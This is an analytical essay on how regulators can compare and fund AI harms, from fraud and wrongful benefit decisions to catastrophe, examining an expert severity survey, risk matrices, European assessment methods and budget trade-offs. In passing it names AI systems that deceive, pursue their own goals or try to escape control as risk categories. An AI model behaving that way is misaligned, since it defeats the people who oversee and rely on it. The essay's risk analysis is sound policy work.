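The regulator can compare three harms in pairs, but an authority responsible for dozens usually wants to rate them all on one scale, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to put everyday AI harms and catastrophes on such a scale.

### A survey of 272 experts

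The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about. A hundred claimed expertise in discrimination and 93 in fraud, but only 34 in environmental harm.

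For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately left these efforts unspecified, so one expert may have imagined much stricter rules than another.

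The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each level by its share of the points and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, experts give 20 percent to level 1, 30 percent each to levels 2 and 3, 15 percent to level 4 and 5 percent to level 5, for a mean of 2.55. These five risks had the highest means under business as usual:

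| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Same chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
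| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Mean severity" is a confusing name, because the figure already includes likelihood. An event that would kill everyone but almost certainly won't happen has a mean severity close to 1.

The risks also overlap. The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while the dangerous capabilities category covers harm from misuse, accident or a system acting against its users' wishes. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a pathogen would fit both, so adding the two probabilities would count that case twice.

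Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The other 19 still had a 5 to 10 percent chance, including discrimination and fraud, which were outside the top five for mean severity.

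Those figures are high for harms that people usually call repairable, and the experts' written comments help to explain them. One wrote that AI scams already exceed a "catastrophic" threshold of $20 billion a year. The survey's threshold was $100 billion, so this expert had apparently added up five years of losses. The scale allowed a steady stream of small losses to count as a catastrophe, whereas the American state laws count only harm from a single incident, which excludes most fraud.

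Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their losses would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. A 5 percent chance of "catastrophe" from fraud or job losses may therefore be a forecast of financial losses rather than mass death.

An average of 5 percent can also hide a sharp split, since it would result if nine experts in ten gave no chance of catastrophe and the tenth gave 50 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that the panel disagreed most about this top level, especially for risks with no historical record.

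They also acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Some participants nominated themselves, and these volunteers may worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do. About 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those estimates are for an event that kills about 800 million people.

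Specialists rated the risks they study, such as weapons or discrimination, so self-selection may raise some estimates more than others and distort the ranking. If people who study weapons tend to be gloomier than other specialists, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone.

One question avoided this problem because the whole panel chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of the panel), power centralization (23.5 percent), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth on this question but only twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that well-publicized risks may come to mind more easily, or that the scale doesn't capture some of what experts care about.

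### What each level treats as equal

The scale defines its levels in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of them show how it compares different kinds of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
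| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1m | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–$100m | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m–$10bn | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
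| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn to over $10tn | Systemic oppression at global scale | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Reversibility appears only in the scale's definitions of environmental damage, so a theft that banks could refund within a week gets the same rating as one that leaves people destitute for life. This gives little support to critics who say that severity scales favor irreversible harm.

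They have a stronger case on discrimination. "Clear to systemic discrimination" is at level 2, alongside non-fatal injuries and a loss of $10,000, which is what four of the invented regulator's fraud victims lose. Apartheid-like conditions are at level 4, alongside a loss of $100 million. Even total oppression within one country can't reach level 5 through this column, because level 5 requires a global scale. A loss of $100 billion does reach level 5, although it is less than a thousandth of annual world output.

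Discrimination can also get a higher rating if it causes other types of harm, because MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied. One expert discussed a formula for kidney function that can make patients from some groups look healthier than they are, so that fewer of them receive transplants. If this caused a few dozen deaths, the physical harm would put it at level 3, and several hundred would put it at level 4. The low rating for discrimination therefore matters most in cases that no other column is likely to cover, where nobody dies and no large sum is lost, such as when a qualified applicant never gets a fair hearing.

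Using only the highest level also has a drawback, because a harm that is severe in one area gets the same rating as one that is severe in all ten.

The scale gives too little weight to the worst catastrophes. Its top level, Level 5, starts at 1 million deaths and includes human extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people, or 8,000 times as many. An expert who sees a 5 percent chance of a million deaths gives the same answer as one who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction, though the expected number of deaths is 50,000 for the first and 400 million for the second. Someone mainly concerned about extinction could object to this scale as strongly as someone mainly concerned about bias.

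Level 5 is also much easier to reach through money than through deaths. At $10 million a life, the price the regulator has been using, the million deaths needed to reach it are worth $10 trillion, but the financial threshold is only $100 billion. This pushes fraud and unemployment up the ranking. It also weakens a conclusion in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. As examples of those frameworks, Saeri and colleagues cite American guidelines for dams, where the main concern is drowning. A 10 percent chance of a million deaths within five years averages 20,000 deaths a year, which hardly anyone would tolerate. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion over the same period averages $2 billion a year worldwide, about a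 tenth of what Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025.

The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six experts who talked through their answers while testing the survey found this too low. By some estimates, cybercrime already costs more than that every year, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to complete.

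A critic could fairly object that the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe because existing harms had already passed it. Under the old threshold, however, several familiar risks would have been rated catastrophic with near certainty, and level 5 would no longer have separated them from anything worse. Adding a sixth level would have addressed both concerns. The new threshold makes it harder for ongoing harms to reach the top level, and the gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion forces people who expect losses in that range to understate or overstate them. One participant asked which level to pick in that case.

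### What an average hides

The five levels are ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 3 but not by any fixed amount. Calculating a mean treats every step as equal, so going from level 1 to level 2 counts as much as going from level 4 to level 5, even though the first may add a few injuries and the second hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another has an even chance of level 1 or level 5. Both risks have a mean level of 3. If the harm is deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second kills more than 500,000 on average.

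The same thing happens in MIT FutureTech's own example, with its mean of 2.55. If each level stands for the smallest number of deaths it allows (none at levels 1 and 2, then 1, 100 and 1 million), the expected number of deaths is

0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,015.3

The 5 percent chance of catastrophe accounts for only a tenth of the mean but nearly all of the expected deaths. If a safeguard reduced every catastrophe to level 4, expected deaths would fall to about 20, but the mean would fall only from 2.55 to 2.50. An official who judged safeguards by the mean would conclude that this one achieved almost nothing.

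The problem affects the survey's real results. In a written comment, one expert gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of level 3 and a 30 percent chance of level 4, for a mean of 3.3. The panel's mean for dangerous capabilities was only 0.19 higher, at 3.49, even though the panel gave them a 21.5 percent chance of being catastrophic and the expert gave discrimination no chance. Mitigation likewise reduced the means by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, but it cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half.

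Renumbering the levels is a good way to check a ranking of this kind. Only the order of the levels has meaning, so 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are as legitimate as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The certain level 3 still has a mean of 3, but the mean for the even chance of the lowest and highest levels rises from 3 to 5.5. If renumbering changes the order of two harms, that order depends on the choice of numbers.

The researchers publish the distribution of points for each risk as well as the mean, and the bar chart in MIT's *Severity & Concern* initially ranks the risks by the share of points given to "catastrophic". That share is a probability, so averaging it across experts makes sense. But it leaves out everything below level 5, so a risk with a 90 percent chance of killing thousands would rank below one with a 5 percent chance of costing $100 billion.

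### Grids of likelihood and severity

Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. The color of each cell shows its priority, typically green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. The grid keeps likelihood and severity separate, but the colors combine them into a single rating.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that risk matrices can rank harms in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a simple matrix divides each into "low" (below 0.5) and "high". A harm is low priority if both are low, medium priority if only one is high, and high priority if both are high.

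| | Likelihood | Severity | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Harm B | 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

Harm B has four times the expected loss of harm A but a lower priority. Cox found that such reversals are most likely when more severe harms are less likely, and that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. In one of his examples, likelihood and severity always add to 0.75, and every medium-priority harm has a smaller expected loss than every low-priority harm. The same general pattern applies here, because ongoing harms are frequent and individually small, while catastrophes are rare and huge.

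Matrices also give the same rating to very different risks. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If the invented regulator's lowest likelihood level were "1 in 1,000 a year or less", all its advisers' estimates for the catastrophe would fall in the same cell, even though the expected losses range from $50 million to $5 billion.

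He also proved that if a matrix has at least three priority levels and meets a few basic conditions, all its cells for the least likely harms must be green, even those for the most severe. One condition is that every harm at the highest priority level has a larger expected loss than every harm at the lowest. The cells must be green because the lowest probability level extends down to zero, so each of its cells includes some harms with almost no expected loss.

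If the grid's cell for rare catastrophes is green, the agency may ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500,000 deaths, but if it is red, a far-fetched story about the end of the world may outrank $1 billion of fraud every year. Using levels that rise by factors of ten would help, because a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance would no longer share a cell. However, the agency would need a fairly good estimate of the catastrophe's probability to choose the right level, and it doesn't have one.

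### Proposals without a common score

Some assessment methods consider both kinds of harm without averaging levels. In November 2024, a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's probability, scale, scope and reversibility, the last three of which are also used in the United Nations' principles for business. HUDERIA doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, so assessors can count both discrimination by a single hiring tool and a system that might kill people as serious.

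An earlier proposal, which the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council, would have combined such factors by adding points. It rated gravity and likelihood on four-level scales and added points for the number of people affected. A very likely minor harm would therefore score the same as a very unlikely catastrophic one that affected as many people, whatever their actual probabilities. The adopted method lists the factors without this formula, which avoids the error but leaves assessors to decide how to weigh the factors against each other.

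HUDERIA assesses one AI system in the setting where it is used. This works well for a benefits office choosing software, because the office can ask claimants what a wrong decision would do to them. The method is harder to apply to a catastrophe that arises from competition between several developers, because each system might look acceptable when assessed alone.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, considering both severity and probability. The assessment must cover illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Non-discrimination is among the rights listed in the Act, so platforms must include it, whereas AI developers can treat it as optional under the EU's code of practice.

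The Act's recitals suggest that platforms consider how many people a harm could affect, whether it could be irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. A harm can therefore be significant because it reaches millions of people or because nobody can undo it. But the Act doesn't set a common scale, and each platform rates harms itself. If one platform rates election interference "high" and another rates it "medium", nobody can tell from the labels which platform has the bigger problem.

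At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends separate thresholds for eight categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. Because each category has its own thresholds, nobody has to decide how many unfair rejections equal one death, and a model can be unacceptable because of discrimination alone.

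Setting a separate threshold for each category of harm is a good way to decide whether to release a model, since a developer can require the model to pass every test. It gives less guidance to a regulator with a limited budget. If one model exceeds the threshold for discrimination and another exceeds the threshold for cyberattacks, the regulator still has to decide which to deal with first. The thresholds could also be stricter in one category than in another, and a regulator can only check this by comparing harms across categories, which separate thresholds were supposed to avoid.

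Claudio Novelli and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), criticize the EU's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by their field of use. They propose assessing risk in realistic scenarios instead, using a method adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An assessor considers the source of danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well anyone could respond. Two hiring tools with the same error rate could then get different ratings if one employer reviewed every rejection and the other reviewed none.

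They add a proportionality test, which courts use when rights or public goals conflict to decide whether a restriction would protect one value enough to justify the damage to another. A ban on automated benefit decisions, for example, would protect families from software errors but might delay payments to everyone. The test is useful because it includes the harm done by the remedy in the assessment, which Saeri and colleagues did not attempt in their survey. Scenarios are harder to build for catastrophes, because an assessor can observe how a benefits office handles complaints but has to guess how an unprecedented failure would unfold.

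### The three harms, scored and described

Over five years, fraud would cost $5 billion and the repairable losses from wrong benefit decisions would cost $600 million. Both would be at level 4 on the survey's scale. The catastrophe would also be at level 4, because it would kill fewer than a million people. All three harms would therefore have the same severity rating, even though the regulator would price the catastrophe's deaths at $5 trillion, a thousand times the cost of the fraud.

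The means are even further from the regulator's earlier results. Fraud and wrong benefit decisions happen every year, so each has a mean of 4. On the highest estimate, the catastrophe has about a 0.5 percent chance of happening within five years, and otherwise causes no harm:

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 4 = 1.015

On the lowest estimate, the catastrophe's mean score is 1.00015. The score ranks the catastrophe last whichever adviser is right, even though its expected loss at the highest estimate is five times that of fraud. A fraud certain to take a total of $10,000 from four people would be at level 2, so its mean of 2 would also place it above the catastrophe. The single score greatly underweights the catastrophe here, whereas critics of severity scales usually complain of the opposite.

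The regulator might object that it serves only 50 million people and should not use worldwide thresholds. Dividing the thresholds by 160, the ratio of the world's population to the country's, lowers level 5 to 6,250 deaths or $625 million. The $600 million in benefit losses now falls in the gap between level 4, which ends at $62.5 million, and level 5. The $5 billion in fraud and the catastrophe's half a million deaths both still reach level 5, so the adjusted scale gives them the same rating.

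A profile keeps the facts apart instead of combining them:

| | Fraud | Wrong benefit decisions | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 400,000 people a year lose $2,500 each | 30,000 households a year lose $4,000 each, and 300 of them also suffer a lasting loss | 500,000 people die |
| Reversibility | Money can be refunded; number of lasting losses unknown | Repairable for 29,700 households but not for 300 | None for the dead, though the country survives |
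| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Distribution | Victims have average incomes | Households have a quarter of the average income | One resident in a hundred; nobody knows who |

The table shows why people disagree about the order. Someone who cares most about the total sum will rank fraud above the benefit decisions, while someone who gives priority to poor households or lasting losses will do the reverse. The table also shows that the figure for lasting fraud losses is missing, which a single number would hide.

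The main weakness of a profile is that it can rank one harm above another only if the first is at least as bad in every row, which isn't true of any pair of these three. Officials still have to decide how much each row matters, and they may do so privately, or stress whichever row supports a decision they have already made. A score with published weights is easier to challenge than a table followed by an unexplained choice. Profiles also take longer to prepare and read, which matters more with 24 harms than with three.

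The regulator can still use scores, because anyone can calculate one from a profile by choosing weights, but a score doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the profile. It could therefore publish the table and then show how the harms rank under two or three sets of weights. The calculation should use dollar amounts and numbers of deaths, with the range of probabilities beside them, because turning the amounts into levels loses most of the difference between the harms.

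If the list is too long for this, the regulator can shorten it by keeping only the harms that stand out in at least one row. All three invented harms would stay on the list.

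## Dividing money and staff between the two kinds of harm

The regulator still has to decide where to spend its next $50 million. It should spend the money where each extra dollar prevents the most harm, which may not be on the worst harm, since that may also be the hardest to reduce.

### What the next dollar prevents

Suppose the regulator can choose among three programs, each costing $50 million a year.

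| Program | Effect | Harm prevented a year | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Cuts fraud by a tenth | $100m | $2 |
| Benefits | Halves the $420m harm from wrong decisions | $210m | $4.20 |
| Catastrophe, if its annual chance is 1 in 100,000 | Cuts that chance by a tenth | $5m | $0.10 |
| Catastrophe, at 1 in 5,000 | Same | $100m | $2 |
| Catastrophe, at 1 in 1,000 | Same | $500m | $10 |

Wrong benefit decisions do less than half as much harm as fraud, but the benefits program prevents twice as much harm as the fraud program. The catastrophe program prevents more expected harm than the benefits program only if the annual chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 2,400. An adviser who puts the chance at 1 in 3,000 would rank the catastrophe as the largest of the three harms, with an expected loss of $1.67 billion. The adviser should still recommend the benefits program, because the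 catastrophe program would prevent a tenth of that loss, or $167 million, which is less than the benefits program prevents.

These results depend on uncertain inputs. The benefits program beats the fraud program only if the regulator values each of the 300 lasting losses at more than about $267,000. The catastrophe program's effect is even harder to estimate. If it cut the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percent instead of 10, it would beat the benefits program only if that probability were above about 1 in 240. The regulator can check the benefits program after a year by counting errors, but nobody can observe whether the chance of a catastrophe has fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5,556. The regulator would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a developer's safeguards held up when outside testers attacked them.

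Returns also tend to fall as spending rises, because an agency usually fixes the easiest problems first. Suppose each further $50 million cuts the remaining harm by the same proportion.

| Successive $50m | Fraud | Benefits | Catastrophe at 1 in 5,000 | Catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100m | $210m | $100m | $500m |
| Second | $90m | $105m | $90m | $450m |
| Third | $81m | $53m | $81m | $405m |
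| Fourth | $73m | $26m | $73m | $365m |

If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 and the budget is $200 million, the best plan is to spend $100 million on benefits and $50 million each on fraud and the catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000, all $200 million should go to the catastrophe, and the benefits program would get nothing until the tenth $50 million. Diminishing returns therefore often favor a mixed budget, but not always.

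A shortage of people can make returns on extra spending fall faster. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when the companies go public and to spend some of the money on AI safety politics. He warns that only a handful of advocacy organizations in Washington could use it, and that pushing them past their limits could provoke a backlash. He is writing about political campaigns, but a regulator could also have trouble finding enough capable people. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and doubling the salary budget won't double their number. An investigator who traces bank transfers can't simply move to that work.

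The first dollars spent on a problem can also achieve very little. Three people may be too few to test an advanced model at all, while ten could do it properly. A regulator that assigns only a token team to preventing a catastrophe could then wrongly conclude that money spent on it is always wasted.

### Whether attention to one harm takes from the other

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this view. The editorial's complaint is easiest to test on the public.

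Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

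Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how much impact it would have, though only the third experiment included all three ratings. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

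| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only hint of distraction, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

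This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. People can also give every harm a high rating, whereas a funder can't spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

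Research on catastrophes seems too small to have displaced much other research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers, or 1.3 percent, addressed catastrophic risk. None of the 2,182 papers named Black communities, and 37 percent didn't describe any harm. Most research in the field examines what models do, such as how they respond to attacks, without saying who gets hurt. An earlier review of 383 papers, described in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, also found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction. Some work on attacks may help prevent catastrophes without mentioning them, so these counts could be too low.

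Counting papers doesn't measure money either. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compared research on the moral status of robots with research on algorithmic harm, and found similar publication activity but large differences in funding and influence on policy. It did not show that one field had displaced the other. Everyday harms may also compete with one another for researchers' attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, and suggests that they favor risks that are already covered by law, easy to measure or of interest to the industry. It acknowledges that this list rests heavily on its authors' own perceptions.

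Legislators in American states have given more attention to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on high-risk systems and automated decisions made up 11.7 percent of the total, compared with 5.4 percent for AI safety and 2.9 percent for frontier or foundation models. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44 percent of state committee reports on AI discussed misinformation and none discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals.

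The trend in 2026 is less reassuring for people worried about discrimination. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, including 14 on companion chatbots, but described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, for example, greatly narrowed its 2024 law. Catastrophe laws probably didn't cause this, since only Illinois's legislature had passed a full frontier safety bill that year. Federal pressure is a more plausible cause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the government to challenge burdensome state AI laws but said it should leave child safety and data centers to the states. States then passed many laws on both.

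Connecticut looks more like a case of substitution. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Connecticut's legislators dropped a broad bill covering developers and users of AI and passed one on frontier developers, chatbots and young people. But the broad approach had already failed in earlier sessions, and Brennen notes that the frontier provision only protects whistleblowers. New York's Senate passed a broad discrimination bill and sent it to the Assembly in June.

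A political bargain could create a real conflict. Leicht describes a draft federal bill that would turn the most ambitious state frontier laws into national rules and, in exchange, override many other state AI laws. If the overridden laws included protections against discrimination or fraud, consumers would lose those protections to gain rules against catastrophe. This is a stronger reason for concern than anything in the survey experiments, though the effect would depend on which state laws survived.

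Members of Congress have also started to spend more time on the risk of extinction from AI. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, as saying that he arranged to meet one member and about six came. They may have taken that time from issues such as taxes or crime rather than from everyday AI harms, since AI came only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters in a ranking by David Shor that Zvi also cites. To show that concern about extinction displaced work on everyday harms, a researcher would need to compare hearings, staff assignments or grants before and after that concern rose.

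### Safeguards that help with both

The conflict would matter less if the same safeguards worked against both kinds of harm. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this case in The Boston Globe in 2023, when they were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that coordinated the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that the "same structural factors" lie behind discrimination, surveillance and threats to civilization, because companies have incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. They also criticized people who talk as if future risks outweigh present harms.

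Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, identify two causes that both kinds of harm share. One is that developers can't reliably make AI systems behave as intended. In their example, a health system used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system underestimated their needs. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for safety and research on social impacts.

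But problems with a common cause may need different remedies. The health system needed a better measure of illness, which would do little to contain an AI system that was trying to escape. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two problems sometimes differs. Their case is strongest for institutions such as auditors, who can demand records about both hiring bias and dangerous capabilities, although they would probably need different specialists to examine each.

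In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics and found overlapping concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But the language model they used to classify the papers labeled 95.4 percent of them as not engaging with the tensions between the fields.

A safeguard that helps with everything is worth funding only if it does more good than dividing the same money between specialized ones. Suppose a $50 million audit program would cut fraud by 5 percent, the harm from wrong benefit decisions by 20 percent and the chance of catastrophe by 4 percent. Suppose also that a specialized program with half its funding would have half its effect.

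| Use of $50m | Prevented at 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 5,000 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared audits | $136m | $174m | $334m |
| Half on benefits, half on catastrophe | $107.5m | $155m | $355m |
| All on benefits | $210m | $210m | $210m |
| All on catastrophe | $5m | $100m | $500m |

Although the audits are never the best choice in this example, they never do very badly, which makes them useful when nobody knows which adviser is right. If the audits cut the harm from wrong benefit decisions by only 10 percent, splitting the money would be better than funding them at both 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000.

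Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. They prefer resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers to report harmful incidents and building early warning systems.

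Resilience can be as valuable as prevention. If better hospitals and emergency plans cut the deaths in the regulator's catastrophe from 500,000 to 450,000, the expected loss would fall by a tenth, just as it would if the catastrophe became a tenth less likely. The hospitals would also treat people in ordinary years.

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor went further and conceded that societies systematically underinvest against catastrophic risks, though they still rejected the case for extinction risk from AI. Pandemics are the clearest example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year, which would be $50 million to $100 million a year in the regulator's country. Yet at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemics since the 2009 swine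 flu outbreak, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations. This underinvestment is a strong argument for spending more to guard against catastrophes, even for people who don't believe that AI might kill everyone.

Resilience depends on people having time to respond and recover. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that they will, because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and quickly exceed the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor take for granted. If this is right, early warning systems and better hospitals may not be enough, and no resilience measure would help after extinction.

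### Where the safeguards conflict

The sharpest conflict is over models whose weights anyone can download. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects any very large terrorist attack that uses AI to involve either such a model or a private one with poor safeguards. A company can filter requests and monitor users only while it keeps the weights private, which is a reason to restrict the release of the most dangerous models.

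Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions make other risks worse by concentrating the market in a few companies. If thousands of organizations depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use that flaw against all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously promote competition, including through open models, but admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that limits on release burden companies that make useful tools rather than the criminals who misuse them.

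In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest danger and argues that defenders need wide access to AI to secure their own systems. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. The disagreement about open models is therefore partly about how likely such a catastrophe is.

A regulator's work doesn't divide neatly between catastrophes and everyday harms. An open model lets outside researchers look for bias, but a scammer can also run it without an account that a provider could close. The regulator would have to estimate both effects before saying which policy on open models helps fraud victims.

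### Dividing a budget when the rule is in dispute

Calculating returns settles the budget only if people accept expected value as the way to compare harms, and some of the regulator's staff may prefer to put rights or catastrophes first. A regulator that can't resolve the dispute could guarantee each kind of harm a minimum share of the budget, divide the budget among the views in proportion to its confidence in each, or leave the two kinds of harm to separate bodies.

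A minimum is the simplest to apply. Suppose the $200 million budget must include at least $50 million for ongoing harms and $50 million for the catastrophe, and the rest goes wherever it prevents the most. With the same diminishing returns as before, the results are:

| Annual chance | Prevented without a minimum | With a minimum | Cost of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $505m | $420m | $85m |
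| 1 in 5,000 | $515m | $515m | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,720m | $1,565m | $155m |

The minimum insures the regulator against trusting the wrong adviser. If the true chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, a regulator that trusted the lowest estimate and spent nothing on the catastrophe would prevent $505 million in harm, compared with $915 million under the minimum. This protection seems worth $85 million when the advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

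Minimums go wrong when they maintain spending without supporting useful work. Signs of this include a rush to fund weak projects in December before the office loses the money, one cybersecurity project counted toward both minimums, and a minimum that stays fixed for years while the evidence changes. A minimum may also be too small to pay for an effective team, in which case the regulator should raise it or drop it.

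Dividing the budget by confidence in each moral view takes the moral disagreement more seriously. If the regulator has 50 percent confidence in expected value, 30 percent in putting rights first and 20 percent in putting catastrophe first, people who hold those views would direct $100 million, $60 million and $40 million respectively. This prevents a view that places enormous value on the far future from determining how the whole budget is spent. That could happen if the regulator averaged the views together, because the stakes under that view are so high.

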